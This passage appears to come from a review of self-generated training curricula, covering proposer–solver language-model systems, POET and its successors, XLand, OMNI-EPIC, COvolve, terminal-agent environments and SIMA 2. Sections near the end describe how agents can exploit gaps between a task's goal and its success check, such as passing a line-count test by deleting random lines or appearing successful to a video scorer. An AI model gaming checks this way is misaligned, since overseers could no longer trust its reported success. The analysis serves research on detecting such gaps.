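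It is odd that a proposer would drift towards such questions, since a question should earn nothing when all the solver's answers agree. The paper's appendix gives a possible explanation, using an example in which Sophie buys 126 seeds, plants 34 and then 58, and the question asks how many are left. The proposer answered 92, while all ten of the solver's attempts correctly gave 34. According to the appendix, such a question earns the maximum reward because no attempt matches the proposer's wrong answer. But the paper's reward formula compares the solver's answers only with one another, so it would give this question zero. The two descriptions can't both be right, so the cause of the drift is unclear.

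With 25% of tokens blocked, 17.6% of the 8B proposer's questions fell within the useful range, and the number of those with a correct stated answer rose from 163 to 325, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The proposer also used 2,868 different tokens instead of 1,881, even though fewer were available at any moment. After five rounds of training, the solver averaged 43.8 on six maths tests over three runs. Without blocking, it averaged 39.4, barely above the untrained model's 38.9.

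About five-sixths of that 4.4-point gain comes from AMC 2023 and the two AIME papers, which together have only 100 problems. The score on MATH-500 fell by 1.8 points. With the 4B models, blocking 25% lowered the average from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3. Dineen and colleagues think a smaller model is less able to find other ways to express itself. Blocking also made the answer keys less accurate. By the fifth round, 32% of the 8B proposer's stated answers were correct, compared with 38% without blocking.

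To separate the quality of the questions from errors in their answers, Dineen and colleagues kept only the fifth-round questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new 4B model on them. The model averaged 41.3 across seven tests when trained on the blocked proposer's questions and 38.2 when trained on the ordinary proposer's. This supports the idea that the blocked proposer wrote better questions.

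Variety may not be the only reason, though. Two other methods that limit how quickly the proposer's choices narrow raised the 8B solver's average to about 41.5, while measures of the questions' structure stayed within 2% of the baseline. Roughly half of the gain therefore appeared without a visible change in the questions. Making the proposer choose its words more randomly failed because the proposer could no longer fill a batch with valid questions.

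The gains over R-Zero aren't comparable, because each team used different tests and ran R-Zero in its own way. A larger limitation is that the runs were short. R-Diverse and vocabulary dropout ran for five rounds, and R-Few's solver trained for 100 steps. In the Lean experiment, the worst padding appeared only after about 4 million attempts, so these runs can't show whether the remedies prevent a collapse or only delay it.

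## How do environments and agents evolve together in POET and its successors?

Before language models began proposing their own tasks, researchers who train simulated agents had asked how long a system can keep setting itself useful tasks. They worked with whole environments instead of single questions. Their aim is open-endedness, in which a process keeps producing new and increasingly complex challenges, along with solutions to them, instead of converging on a fixed endpoint. Zong and colleagues add that the novelty has to be meaningful, which rules out a program that prints random mazes forever. These researchers usually take natural evolution as their model, since it produced both trees with high leaves and giraffes that can reach them.

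### A population of obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system from Uber's AI laboratory that invents obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them. Each agent is a simulated two-legged robot that must walk from left to right. A small neural network takes 24 measurements as input, ten of them distances to the terrain, and controls the hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 for falling, which also ends the attempt. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

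POET describes each course with a few numbers that set the ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A random seed fixes the exact layout. POET begins with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three operations.

1. Each agent trains in its own course. The system tries 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's network and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored higher, a method called evolution strategies.
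2. At intervals, the system makes new courses by randomly changing the numbers of existing ones whose agents score at least 200. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's agent and survives only if that agent scores between 50 and 300 on it. The system ranks the survivors by novelty and admits a few. When the population is full, the oldest courses leave.
3. Also at intervals, the system tries every agent in every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If the best newcomer outscores the resident agent, a copy of the newcomer replaces it.

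The limits of 50 and 300 keep the courses at a useful difficulty. A score below 50 means the course is too hard for now, and one above 300 means it is too easy. R-Zero's target of one-half agreement is meant to do the same for questions. Because the score rewards partial progress, POET can admit a course that no agent has yet completed. An earlier system, minimal criterion coevolution (2017), rejected any maze that none of its current agents could solve, so its mazes could grow harder only by random drift.

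POET measures a course's novelty as the average distance between its numbers and those of the five most similar courses. The comparison includes retired courses, so an old course doesn't count as novel if POET brings it back, much as R-Diverse's memory discourages repeating old questions.

POET has no trained proposer. It creates new courses by randomly changing existing ones and keeps those that pass a fixed test. Because nothing in the system learns from a reward for setting tasks, the padding that appeared in the Lean experiment has no obvious way to develop. Most of the changes are wasted, however, and the system can attempt up to 512 new courses at a time to find a few good ones.

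### Training directly on the hardest courses

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents needed POET to solve the courses it generated. They trained new agents from scratch on courses that POET had solved, using the same optimisation method and five runs per course.

| Course from POET | Best score of five agents trained only on that course (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Very rough ground | 39.6 |
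| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Steep downward steps | 24.0 |
| Mixed gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

The agents learned to walk to the first difficult obstacle and stand still until time ran out. Standing still avoided the 100-point penalty for falling, and small changes to the network only made the agents fall, so training stopped improving them.

A hand-designed curriculum was a stronger baseline. It started on flat ground and raised each obstacle setting in small random steps until the course matched the target. The agent moved on whenever it scored 200, the score at which POET lets a course produce new ones. Wang and colleagues sampled 18 target courses from three POET runs and ran the curriculum five times on each. They sorted the courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values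 in a standard hard version of this walking task are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. The curriculum often solved courses that met one condition, but it ended well short of the target on those that met two or three.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues gave the progression as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors, but that budget left out every other course POET was training. A run with 20 courses and 25,200 iterations takes up to 504,000 training steps, and nobody knows in advance which courses will matter. The targets were also courses POET had already created and solved. POET might never have produced anything like a course chosen by someone else, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching a particular goal. The experiment is good evidence that gradual steps towards a target aren't always enough, but weaker evidence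 that POET is an efficient way to reach one.

Each of the three runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

### Stepping stones

A stepping stone is a skill or solution that turns out to be necessary for a later achievement, even if the two seem unrelated. POET finds stepping stones by testing for them.

In one POET run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. This worked, but it left the agent stuck, because any small change towards standing made it slower or less stable. At iteration 400, POET modified the flat course to create a new one with small stumps, and a copy of the agent began to train there. Crouching made the copy trip, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, a copy of the standing agent replaced the crouching one on the flat course.

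Without this transfer, the crouching agent scored 309 after 3,000 further iterations and kept much the same gait, while the agent that had learned to stand reached 349. Training on a harder course had improved performance on an easier one, a route that a curriculum moving only from easy to hard would exclude.

To measure how much transfer matters overall, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer switched off. These runs covered less of the range of possible courses and solved none that met all three conditions.

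### Enhanced POET

POET's measure of novelty depends on the numbers that describe a course, so it works only for courses of that kind. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a measure based on how the agents perform. The system runs every current and retired agent in a new course, limits their scores to a fixed range, and ranks the agents. A course is novel if the agents rank in a different order on it than on other courses.

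Suppose the system scores first, second and third place among three agents as 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On flat ground, agent A comes first, B second and C last, because C wastes energy walking with one leg raised. The agents finish in the same order on a gentle slope, so its distance from the flat course is 0. On a course with high stumps, C's raised leg is an advantage and the order reverses, so the distance from the flat course is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41.

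R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions, and R-Diverse compares their solutions. Enhanced POET compares how tasks affect a varied set of solvers, so it needs no knowledge of what the tasks contain. Most proposer–solver systems lack the varied set this requires because they train a single solver. A course that is harder for every agent by the same amount would also not count as new. On the original kind of course, this measure produced the same range and difficulty as the hand-made measure, but it took 82% more computation.

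A second change made transfer stricter by requiring a newcomer to beat the best of the resident's five most recent scores, both before and after a training step. The share of attempts that replaced the resident fell from 50% to 22%, yet POET produced courses as varied and as hard as before with about a fifth less computation. Many of the original transfers had therefore resulted from lucky scores rather than useful skills.

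The third change was to generate the courses with a small neural network, which outputs the height of the ground at each horizontal position. The network starts out very simple, so early courses are flat or sloping. Random changes add units and connections, and the landscapes become more irregular.

To judge whether the system was still inventing new challenges, Wang and colleagues counted the novel environments it had created and solved. An environment counted if it was neither too hard nor too easy when tested against every agent the run had produced so far, and if some agent eventually solved it.

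The original POET's count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses take longer to solve. These are medians of five runs, each of which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Agents trained directly on late courses failed again, as did agents trained on a version of each course whose hills grew gradually from flat to full height.

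The count measures what the whole population has done, and no single agent can do all of it. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from one run on its first 80 courses and found that most were specialists. Agents from late in the run often failed on earlier courses, so a rising count doesn't mean any one agent is becoming more generally capable.

### Replaying and editing levels

Other researchers wanted to train one capable agent with less compute. They worked with levels, the individual layouts that a game or simulator generates from a random seed.

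*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) kept the generator unchanged and changed only how levels are chosen. After each attempt, the method scores the level by the average gap between the reward the agent predicted and the reward it then received. The gap should be small on levels the agent always solves or always fails, and large on those it is just learning to solve. The method sometimes plays a new level and otherwise replays an old one, chosen mostly by the rank of its score. With three levels and the simplest setting, the top-ranked level receives 55% of the choices made by rank, the second 27% and the third 18%. The other replays go to levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores are out of date.

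The method matched the best earlier method on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the games. Combined with that earlier method, it raised the average test score by more than 76% over standard training. Levels with random outcomes could mislead it because their rewards never become predictable, like the white noise in Schmidhuber's example. The selection rule is still used, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

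*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modified this method to give it a guarantee like that of PAIRED, the maze-building system based on regret. The modified method uses new levels only for scoring and trains the agent only on replayed ones. If training reaches a state where neither the agent nor the choice of levels can do better by changing, the agent's largest regret on any level is as small as possible, but training may never reach such a state in practice.

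Replay still depends on useful levels turning up by chance, which becomes less likely as levels grow more complex and the agent improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small random edits to levels the agent has just practised, such as adding a few walls to a maze or moving the goal. ACCEL keeps an edited level if the agent's estimated regret there is high. This assumes that small edits change regret only a little, so edited versions of a useful level are probably useful too.

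ACCEL started from empty rooms and soon produced mazes with more walls and longer solutions than the other methods did. Its agents solved nearly all of the mazes designed by people, while agents trained with replay alone solved fewer than 80%. Each method had five training runs.

Parker-Holder and colleagues criticise POET for its hand-set score range of 50 to 300, which fits only the walking task, whereas the regret measure used in ACCEL applies to any task with a score. They report that ACCEL reached walking courses about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the simulated experience, on a single graphics processor. They did not run POET themselves because of the computation it requires, so the comparison relies on POET's published results. It also covers only how hard the courses became, while POET's population was also meant to produce many different solutions.

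These results suggest a different view of the proposer than Absolute Zero's do. According to Parker-Holder and colleagues, PAIRED's main weakness was that its adversary was hard to train, and choosing among random levels had worked better in practice than any trained designer. ACCEL continued that pattern by making random edits to levels and filtering them well.

### XLand

DeepMind applied the same idea on a much larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulator of three-dimensional worlds for one or more players. A task combines a world, a goal for each player, and the agents that control the other players. The goals consist of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one, joined by "and" and "or". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent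 and the other's is not to be seen.

A program generates tasks at random, and a filter decides which ones an agent trains on. The filter runs the agent and a control player, which acts at random, ten times each. It accepts the task if

- the agent rarely achieves a high score,
- the agent reliably does better than the control player, and
- the control player does badly.

An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns a point for every step on which its goal is met. In one example, the agent has to beat the control player by more than 2 points in all ten attempts and never score above 450. The comparison with the control player excludes impossible tasks, where neither the agent nor a random player can score, and possible tasks that the agent hasn't begun to learn.

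POET's thresholds stay fixed, but XLand's change during training. XLand trains several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent is at least as good as another across the whole range of test games, and better in some part of it, its weights replace the weaker agent's. The weaker agent also gets its thresholds, with small random changes.

Stooke and colleagues repeated the process for five generations, with each new population first learning to imitate the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, an agent earned points for reaching its goal and then for undoing it. This resembles the game between Alice and Bob, with one player in both roles. The accepted tasks became harder without any instruction to make them so, with stronger opponents and more direct competition.

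The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of the test tasks, none of which it had trained on. The rest turned out to be impossible, such as one that required making an opponent pick something up. One point in 900 is a low bar, but on 90% of the test games the agent reached at least 82% of a reference score that the team had estimated from other trained agents.

Removing the task filter lowered performance on the agent's weakest games by about 65%, the largest loss from removing any part in that experiment. In an earlier stage, agents without the filter or the goal-reversing game learned nothing useful. The results support filtering tasks to suit the learner, but they don't show that a trained proposer would add anything.

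Each agent used eight Google TPU chips and processed about 50,000 steps per second. At that rate, the 20 billion steps of the later experiments would take about four and a half days per agent.

### What the designer's encoding allows

All of these systems search a space of environments that people defined beforehand. POET can widen a gap only up to a fixed maximum, and it can't add a ladder or a door. The robot's body is also fixed, which limits the obstacles it can cross. ACCEL moves walls and goals in a maze. XLand has three colours and four shapes of object, and no combination of its goals requires an agent to count or read.

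Enhanced POET provides the best evidence that such limits matter. Wang and colleagues attribute the original system's plateau to its small set of obstacles. Their comparison of the two systems changed both the terrain and the algorithm, so the terrain may not fully explain the difference. But in separate tests on the old terrain, the two changes to the algorithm affected the computation needed to find hard courses more than the kinds of course found. They expect even Enhanced POET to run out of new challenges eventually, once it has generated every kind of terrain the robot can physically cross.

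Zong and colleagues compared results across many papers and found that gains from this kind of training usually shrink as it approaches a plateau. They consider the fixed rules for changing agents and environments a more important limit, and propose letting the system revise those rules too. Very few existing systems do so.

A richer encoding also makes the search harder. Random changes to five obstacle settings often produce a walkable course. A computer program could describe almost any environment, but random changes to its code would usually break it. The random mutation used in POET and ACCEL is therefore hard to apply to programs, and later researchers had language models make the changes instead.

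## What changed when language models began to write the environments?

Language models can usually write a program that runs and can often repair one that doesn't. If a model writes the environment's code, a new course can include features nobody planned for, such as a moving bridge, rather than only varying a fixed set of settings like POET's.

A wider choice of tasks creates a new problem, because an agent can keep practising tasks that are new and learnable but worthless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new positions. *OMNI* uses a language model to select the tasks worth learning, because the model's training text contains so much of what people have written about what interests or bores them.

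### Judging what is interesting

Earlier researchers had tried to define interestingness with a formula, such as a measure of novelty. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent trained on such a formula tends to satisfy it without doing anything interesting, for example by producing many trivial variations that count as new.

They tested their alternative in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent could practise 15 useful tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. The researchers added 90 repetitive tasks, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. A curriculum gave more weight to tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing fastest. GPT-3 was then given a list of the tasks the agent did well and predicted which of the others people would find interesting. The system cut the weight of the tasks GPT-3 did not pick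 to a thousandth.

The table gives medians of ten runs, and a task counts as learned at a success rate of 20%.

| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned | Useful tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on useful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgment | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The agent with GPT-3's help also learned more of the repetitive tasks, although it rarely practised them. In a second world with 1,364 tasks, agents trained with the three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

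GPT-3's choices worked about as well as a perfect list of the useful tasks. But the researchers had made the dull tasks by repeating, combining or rewording the useful ones, so the experiment shows that a language model recognises repetition. It is weaker evidence that a model can tell which of several new tasks will be useful later.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well as the task

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environment too. The system trains a simulated robot, modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, that can move, turn and jump. Each cycle has six steps.

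1. An archive stores every task so far as a short description and a Python program. It includes tasks that the robot failed to learn, and it starts with three seed descriptions.
2. The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be interesting and within the robot's reach.
3. A language model turns the description into code that places the objects, moves them, calculates the reward and ends the attempt. It also writes a function called get_success, which decides whether the robot has done the task. If the code fails to run, the model sees the error message and can make up to five repairs.
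4. A language model compares the finished task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
5. A robot trains on the task, starting from the weights of the robot that solved the most similar one.
6. If get_success reports success, the task enters the archive as learned. Otherwise the model changes the environment and the robot tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, the task enters the archive as failed.

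In one run, after robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model wrote a bridge with both. When a robot failed an obstacle course, the model wrote one with fewer obstacles. Like POET, the system uses solved tasks as stepping stones, but it uses a language model to judge what the robot can learn next, whereas POET used score limits.

That run produced 16 tasks that the robot learned, 6 that it failed to learn and 1 that the model rejected as uninteresting. Faldor and colleagues did five such runs and kept them short because of the cost. They also did longer runs that skipped training and assumed that the robot succeeded every time. In those, the full system covered a wider range of tasks than versions without the archive or without the step that judges whether a task is interesting.

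They also adapted Enhanced POET's count of new environments created and solved, counting only tasks that a language model finds interesting. The full system's count rose throughout the runs and was higher than those of both reduced versions. This measure favours the full system because one reduced version had no instruction to generate interesting tasks. Each robot learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't show that any robot became more capable in general.

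Both systems relied on language models that are now several generations old, and OMNI-EPIC's worlds had to run in one physics simulator. Later systems kept the basic design. According to Zong and colleagues, EnvGen (2024) rewrites environments to target an agent's weak skills, and DiCode (2026) creates new game levels from the most valuable ones in its archive.

### COvolve: programs against programs

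In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, March 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes both the agents and their environments. Each agent is a policy, here an ordinary Python program that reads the state of the world and returns an action. No neural network is trained, including GPT-5.2, so only the collection of programs improves.

1. GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of the latest policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
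2. The system runs every policy in every environment so far, for 100 episodes each, and records the success rates.
3. It calculates how often to use each policy so that the lowest success rate in any environment is as high as possible.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of the newest environment, and the system keeps the one in which this mixture of policies does worst.

This is a two-player zero-sum game because the environment designer gains whatever success rate the policies lose. The mixture in the third step is the policy side's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

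The mixture guards against forgetting. Suppose policy A succeeds in 100% of episodes in an old maze and 20% in a new one, while the newer policy B succeeds in 40% and 80%. Choosing A for a third of the episodes and B for the rest gives 60% in both mazes. A, B and the mixture all average 60% over the two mazes. A mixture can never have a higher average than its best member, but it can have a higher success rate in the maze where it does worst.

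Sygkounas and colleagues tried the method in three domains.

- In grid mazes, the environments grew from empty rooms to dense walls with locked doors and hidden keys.
- In a two-dimensional navigation game, open spaces became narrow corridors.
- In the driving simulator CARLA, empty streets filled with pedestrians and with drivers who brake suddenly or run red lights.

As the environments accumulated, the latest policy did worse on the older ones, while the mixture maintained its performance on all of them. The mixture had the least potential to help in the mazes, because the latest policy there was also the best single policy on average.

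The researchers then tested the policies on standard environments that were not part of the process. The navigation game has no such benchmark. The table shows average scores, where 1 is the best possible, with standard deviations over two runs.

| Unseen environment | Latest policy only | Every policy equally often | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 1.00 |
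| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 ± 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 1.00 |
| A new town in CARLA | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

The mazes are simpler than those COvolve had evolved, and the latest policy solved them as well as the mixture did. Only the driving test showed a difference between the two, and a gap of 0.09 over two runs is weak evidence. The evidence for the curriculum is better, since GPT-5.2 failed every time it had to write a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain.

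COvolve's environment designer succeeds when the policies fail, so it has an incentive to build environments that can't be solved, such as a maze with the goal walled in. Sygkounas and colleagues avoid this by having GPT-5.2 build environments from prewritten helper functions that keep them solvable. These functions also restrict what the model can build, so the search covers far fewer environments than Python could express.

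### Harder worlds for terminal agents

*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, Tencent, September 2026) is about practical computer work rather than games. A terminal agent is a language model that operates a computer by typing commands. Each environment consists of an instruction, a prepared set of files and software, and tests that check whether the agent has done the job.

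The method starts from existing environments and makes each one harder, step by step, for up to 15 generations. Fan and colleagues treat a solution as a chain of situations, each of which calls for a skill, and define its difficulty as

difficulty = the sum over all steps of −log P(situation) − log P(skill, given the situation)

Here P measures how common something is in the world, which a research agent can estimate by searching the web. Suppose one comparable task in ten involves a certain situation, and one in twenty of those situations requires a certain skill. That step adds about 2.3 + 3.0 = 5.3. If half of those situations required the skill, the step would add only 3.0. A model can therefore make a task harder by adding steps, choosing a rarer situation or requiring a rarer skill, without running the learner.

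The learner's results affect only when training moves to the next environment, which happens once the learner succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts at the current one.

Fan and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models for 200 steps and compared three sources of environments. The table gives each model's best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

| Source of training environments | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
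|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step evolution, without the learner | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| New environments aimed at the learner's failures every 50 steps | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Several failed environments merged into one | 60.0% | 52.8% |

Step-by-step evolution improved the two models by 14.4 and 18.0 points. These gains are based on peak scores from tests run every ten steps on the benchmark itself, which inflates the results of all three methods, but the gaps are large.

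In this comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the environments, and the weaker Qwen models learned from them. So far the experiment shows that a strong model can write good environments for weaker ones. Fan and colleagues promise that a later version of the paper will include results for a single model that both writes the environments and learns from them.

The result also complicates the case for co-evolution, since environments designed without any knowledge of the learner outperformed those that targeted its mistakes. Fan and colleagues explain that a learner's failures become rare as it improves, leaving fewer to target. However, they used their own implementations of both rival methods, and the one that targets failures might have done better with more frequent updates.

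### What a model supplies in SIMA 2

SIMA 2 is an agent that plays three-dimensional video games using only the picture on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Google DeepMind's November announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), presents it as a gaming companion, while the December technical report, also titled *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), explains how it trains itself. The team started from a small version of Google's Gemini and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing. The agent then practised in worlds that were new to it, with other models taking over parts of the process.

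| Experiment | World | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed tasks | A commercial Viking survival game | A fixed list from people | Gemini |
| ASKA, full system | The same game | Gemini, during play | Gemini |
| Genie 3 | A model that generates the scene as the agent moves | A fixed list, split into training and test tasks | Gemini |

In the full system, Gemini uses the current state of the game to set a task that the agent can probably achieve. It also receives the agent's past scores, so it can set more practice on weak skills. Another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 for completing the task without needless actions, where 50 counts as success. The agent trains on these scored attempts. Neither Gemini model learns, so the task setter is a frozen proposer.

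At first, the agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of the fixed tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of recordings of experienced players. The Gemini model that trained the agent also assigned these scores, so they partly measure how well the agent meets that model's criteria.

The test of the full system is more convincing because the game itself, not Gemini, determined what the agent could build. People instructed the agent as it worked through the game's sequence of inventions, and it got as far as building a shelter within an hour, much further than before the self-training.

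In the Genie 3 experiment, the agent mainly practised finding its way around city scenes, for example to a lollipop in a candy shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the natural-landscape test tasks, which it had never practised. This was the only one of the three experiments in which a model supplied the world, and its task list was fixed, so none of the three had models supply the world, the tasks and the score together.

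Google DeepMind has since released a newer world model, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced in *Genie 4* in October. It has sound, better physics and control through Gemini. It succeeds Genie 3 but does not replace the SIMA 2 agent, which Google DeepMind's website still listed under its SIMA agents in November 2026.

### When the proposer also writes the test

Absolute Zero gets its correct answers by running the proposed program, but an environment written by a model has no such safeguard. The proposer writes both a description of the goal and a check for success, and the two can disagree. The agent learns to satisfy the check, so it can exploit any mismatch.

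The second half of the OMNI paper contains small examples of such gaps. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote the success conditions, which also determined the agent's reward. One task was to slice a potato with a knife. GPT-4's conditions were that the agent sees a potato, then the agent sees a knife, and then the potato is sliced. They don't require the agent to pick up the knife. In another example, the code required a knife in a pot, but GPT-4's description asked for a spatula in the pot and the knife in the microwave. An agent that followed this description would have failed.

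OMNI-EPIC uses separate functions for reward and success. For a task such as running forward, the reward function can encourage speed and a natural stride, while get_success checks only whether the robot has passed a certain point. Faldor and colleagues argue that get_success is harder to exploit because the robot never trains on it. But if get_success wrongly returns true, the task enters the archive as learned, and the model goes on to write harder versions of a task that no robot has learned.

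Faldor and colleagues ran a study with 50 participants, whose judgments agreed with get_success 72.7% of the time. At that rate, people would dispute about 6 of the 22 verdicts in the run described above. Faldor and colleagues had also tried models that judge images, but these were even less reliable at the time.

Fan and colleagues add two automatic checks on each environment's test. The reference solution must pass the test, and doing nothing must fail it. Suppose a task is to remove the duplicate lines from a file, and the test only counts the remaining lines. The reference solution passes and an untouched file fails, so the environment passes both checks, but an agent could earn the full reward by deleting the right number of lines at random.

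A third verifier, which applies a list of quality rules, might catch this. During development, people also reviewed the accepted environments, and the team turned each fault they found into a new rule. Faults are common in environments from other sources too. In public collections, Fan and colleagues found broken environments and instructions that didn't match their tests. They kept only 127 of the 47,678 public environments they gathered, though they rejected some for being too easy.

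SIMA 2 has no code to check, because commercial games rarely reveal their internal state. Gemini scores videos of the agent instead, and the team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of videos. People often disagree about whether an agent has succeeded, so the team collected five ratings per video for its human evaluations. Training on a score from video can reward an agent for looking successful when it isn't, and a small set of videos made before training can't show whether the agent has learned to do this.

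### How closed is the loop?

In a fully closed loop, the same learning system would invent the environments, act in them and improve at both. OMNI-EPIC, COvolve, Tencent's terminal environments and SIMA 2 do not fully close the loop, because the models that build the environments or set the tasks never learn from the results.

Narrower systems come closer. In Self-play SWE-RL, one model learns to break software and to repair it, but people wrote the software and its tests. The proposer in SPADE earns a reward for the games it invents. WebEvolver, by Zong and colleagues, trains a web-browsing agent together with a model that imitates web pages, but that model learns to copy an existing environment rather than invent a harder one.

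Zong and colleagues conclude that most current systems are local loops, which pair an agent with one changing part, such as its tasks or its rewards. Adding more changing parts makes it harder to tell which one caused an improvement, and an agent's success can rise because it has learned to exploit its evaluator. They recommend testing such systems with evaluators not used in training and removing components one at a time.

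In a Chinese Academy of Sciences survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) still list co-evolution among emerging directions. They distinguish two kinds of environment. Those written as code, such as OMNI-EPIC's, can include reliable checks, while those generated by a neural network, such as Genie 3's, can vary without limit but are harder to verify. Li and colleagues see combining the two as a way forward.

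They also found that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but methods for measuring its diversity, complexity and realism are not. Without such measures, it is hard to tell whether a model's later environments offer something new to learn or are only longer versions of its earlier ones.

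## Do models gain new abilities from tasks they set themselves?

Benchmark scores rise in most proposer–solver systems, for several possible reasons. The proposer may have learned to choose good tasks, or the solver may have benefited from practicing on whatever questions a model writes when prompted. The solver may also have learned nothing new, and may just be more consistent at giving right answers it used to give occasionally.

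### Does training the proposer help?

One experiment keeps the loop running but updates only the solver. Zhao and colleagues did this for Absolute Zero, and *CompassPlay* includes a rerun with a Coder model. Huang and colleagues trained solvers on questions from R-Zero's proposer before any training. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, made the same comparison in their own runs of R-Zero. Jiang and colleagues tested OPT-Zero, their system for planning problems. Each team averaged results over different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

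| Experiment | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5 7B, overall | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero, rerun in *CompassPlay*, 7B Coder, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| The same rerun, maths | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 4B, maths | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 8B, maths | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker 3B, maths | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
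| R-Zero, OctoThinker 8B, maths | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |
| R-Zero, rerun by Deng and colleagues, OctoThinker 3B, maths | 23.42 | 27.50 | 25.94 |
| The same rerun, Qwen3 4B | 43.63 | 45.68 | 45.93 |
| The same rerun, Qwen3 8B | 44.13 | 51.78 | 52.88 |
| OPT-Zero, Qwen3 8B, planning problems | 68.4 | 84.3 | 90.3 |

In eight of the eleven rows, the solver made at least two-thirds of its gain with an untrained proposer. The three exceptions come from Huang and colleagues' own runs. In the clearest of them, training the proposer raised the 4B model's gain from 2.4 points to 7.4. When Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training the proposer added only a quarter of a point, and with the 3B model it lowered the score. The two teams' scores for the untrained 8B model also differ by 4.5 points, so differences in grading may explain part of the conflict.

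"Untrained" means different things in these rows. Absolute Zero uses the same weights for the proposer and the solver, so its proposer changes whenever the solver learns, even without a reward for proposing good tasks. R-Zero's untrained proposer remains the base model throughout.

Zhao and colleagues concede that training the proposer may not be the most critical part of their system for now, and suspect that the proposer and solver roles interfere with each other. Chae and colleagues found that a 3B model's output stayed more varied when they withheld updates from the proposer's role than under full training. They suggest that updating one model for both roles doubles the pressure towards uniform output, which is one possible mechanism for the interference.

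The rerun in *CompassPlay* is too noisy to settle the matter. The model scored higher on MATH-500 without proposer training (66.1%) than with it (60.7%), but lower on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 (37.7% without, 43.9% with). There was only one run without proposer training.

The case for training the proposer is stronger in longer runs. In the Lean experiments of Bailey and colleagues, a frozen proposer that saw the unsolved target theorems helped the solver prove more of them than reinforcement learning on the targets alone. But the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, so the number suitable for training fell. Once none are left, the method amounts to plain reinforcement learning on the targets. A trained proposer did better than the frozen one, even without the Guide that scored its theorems for quality.

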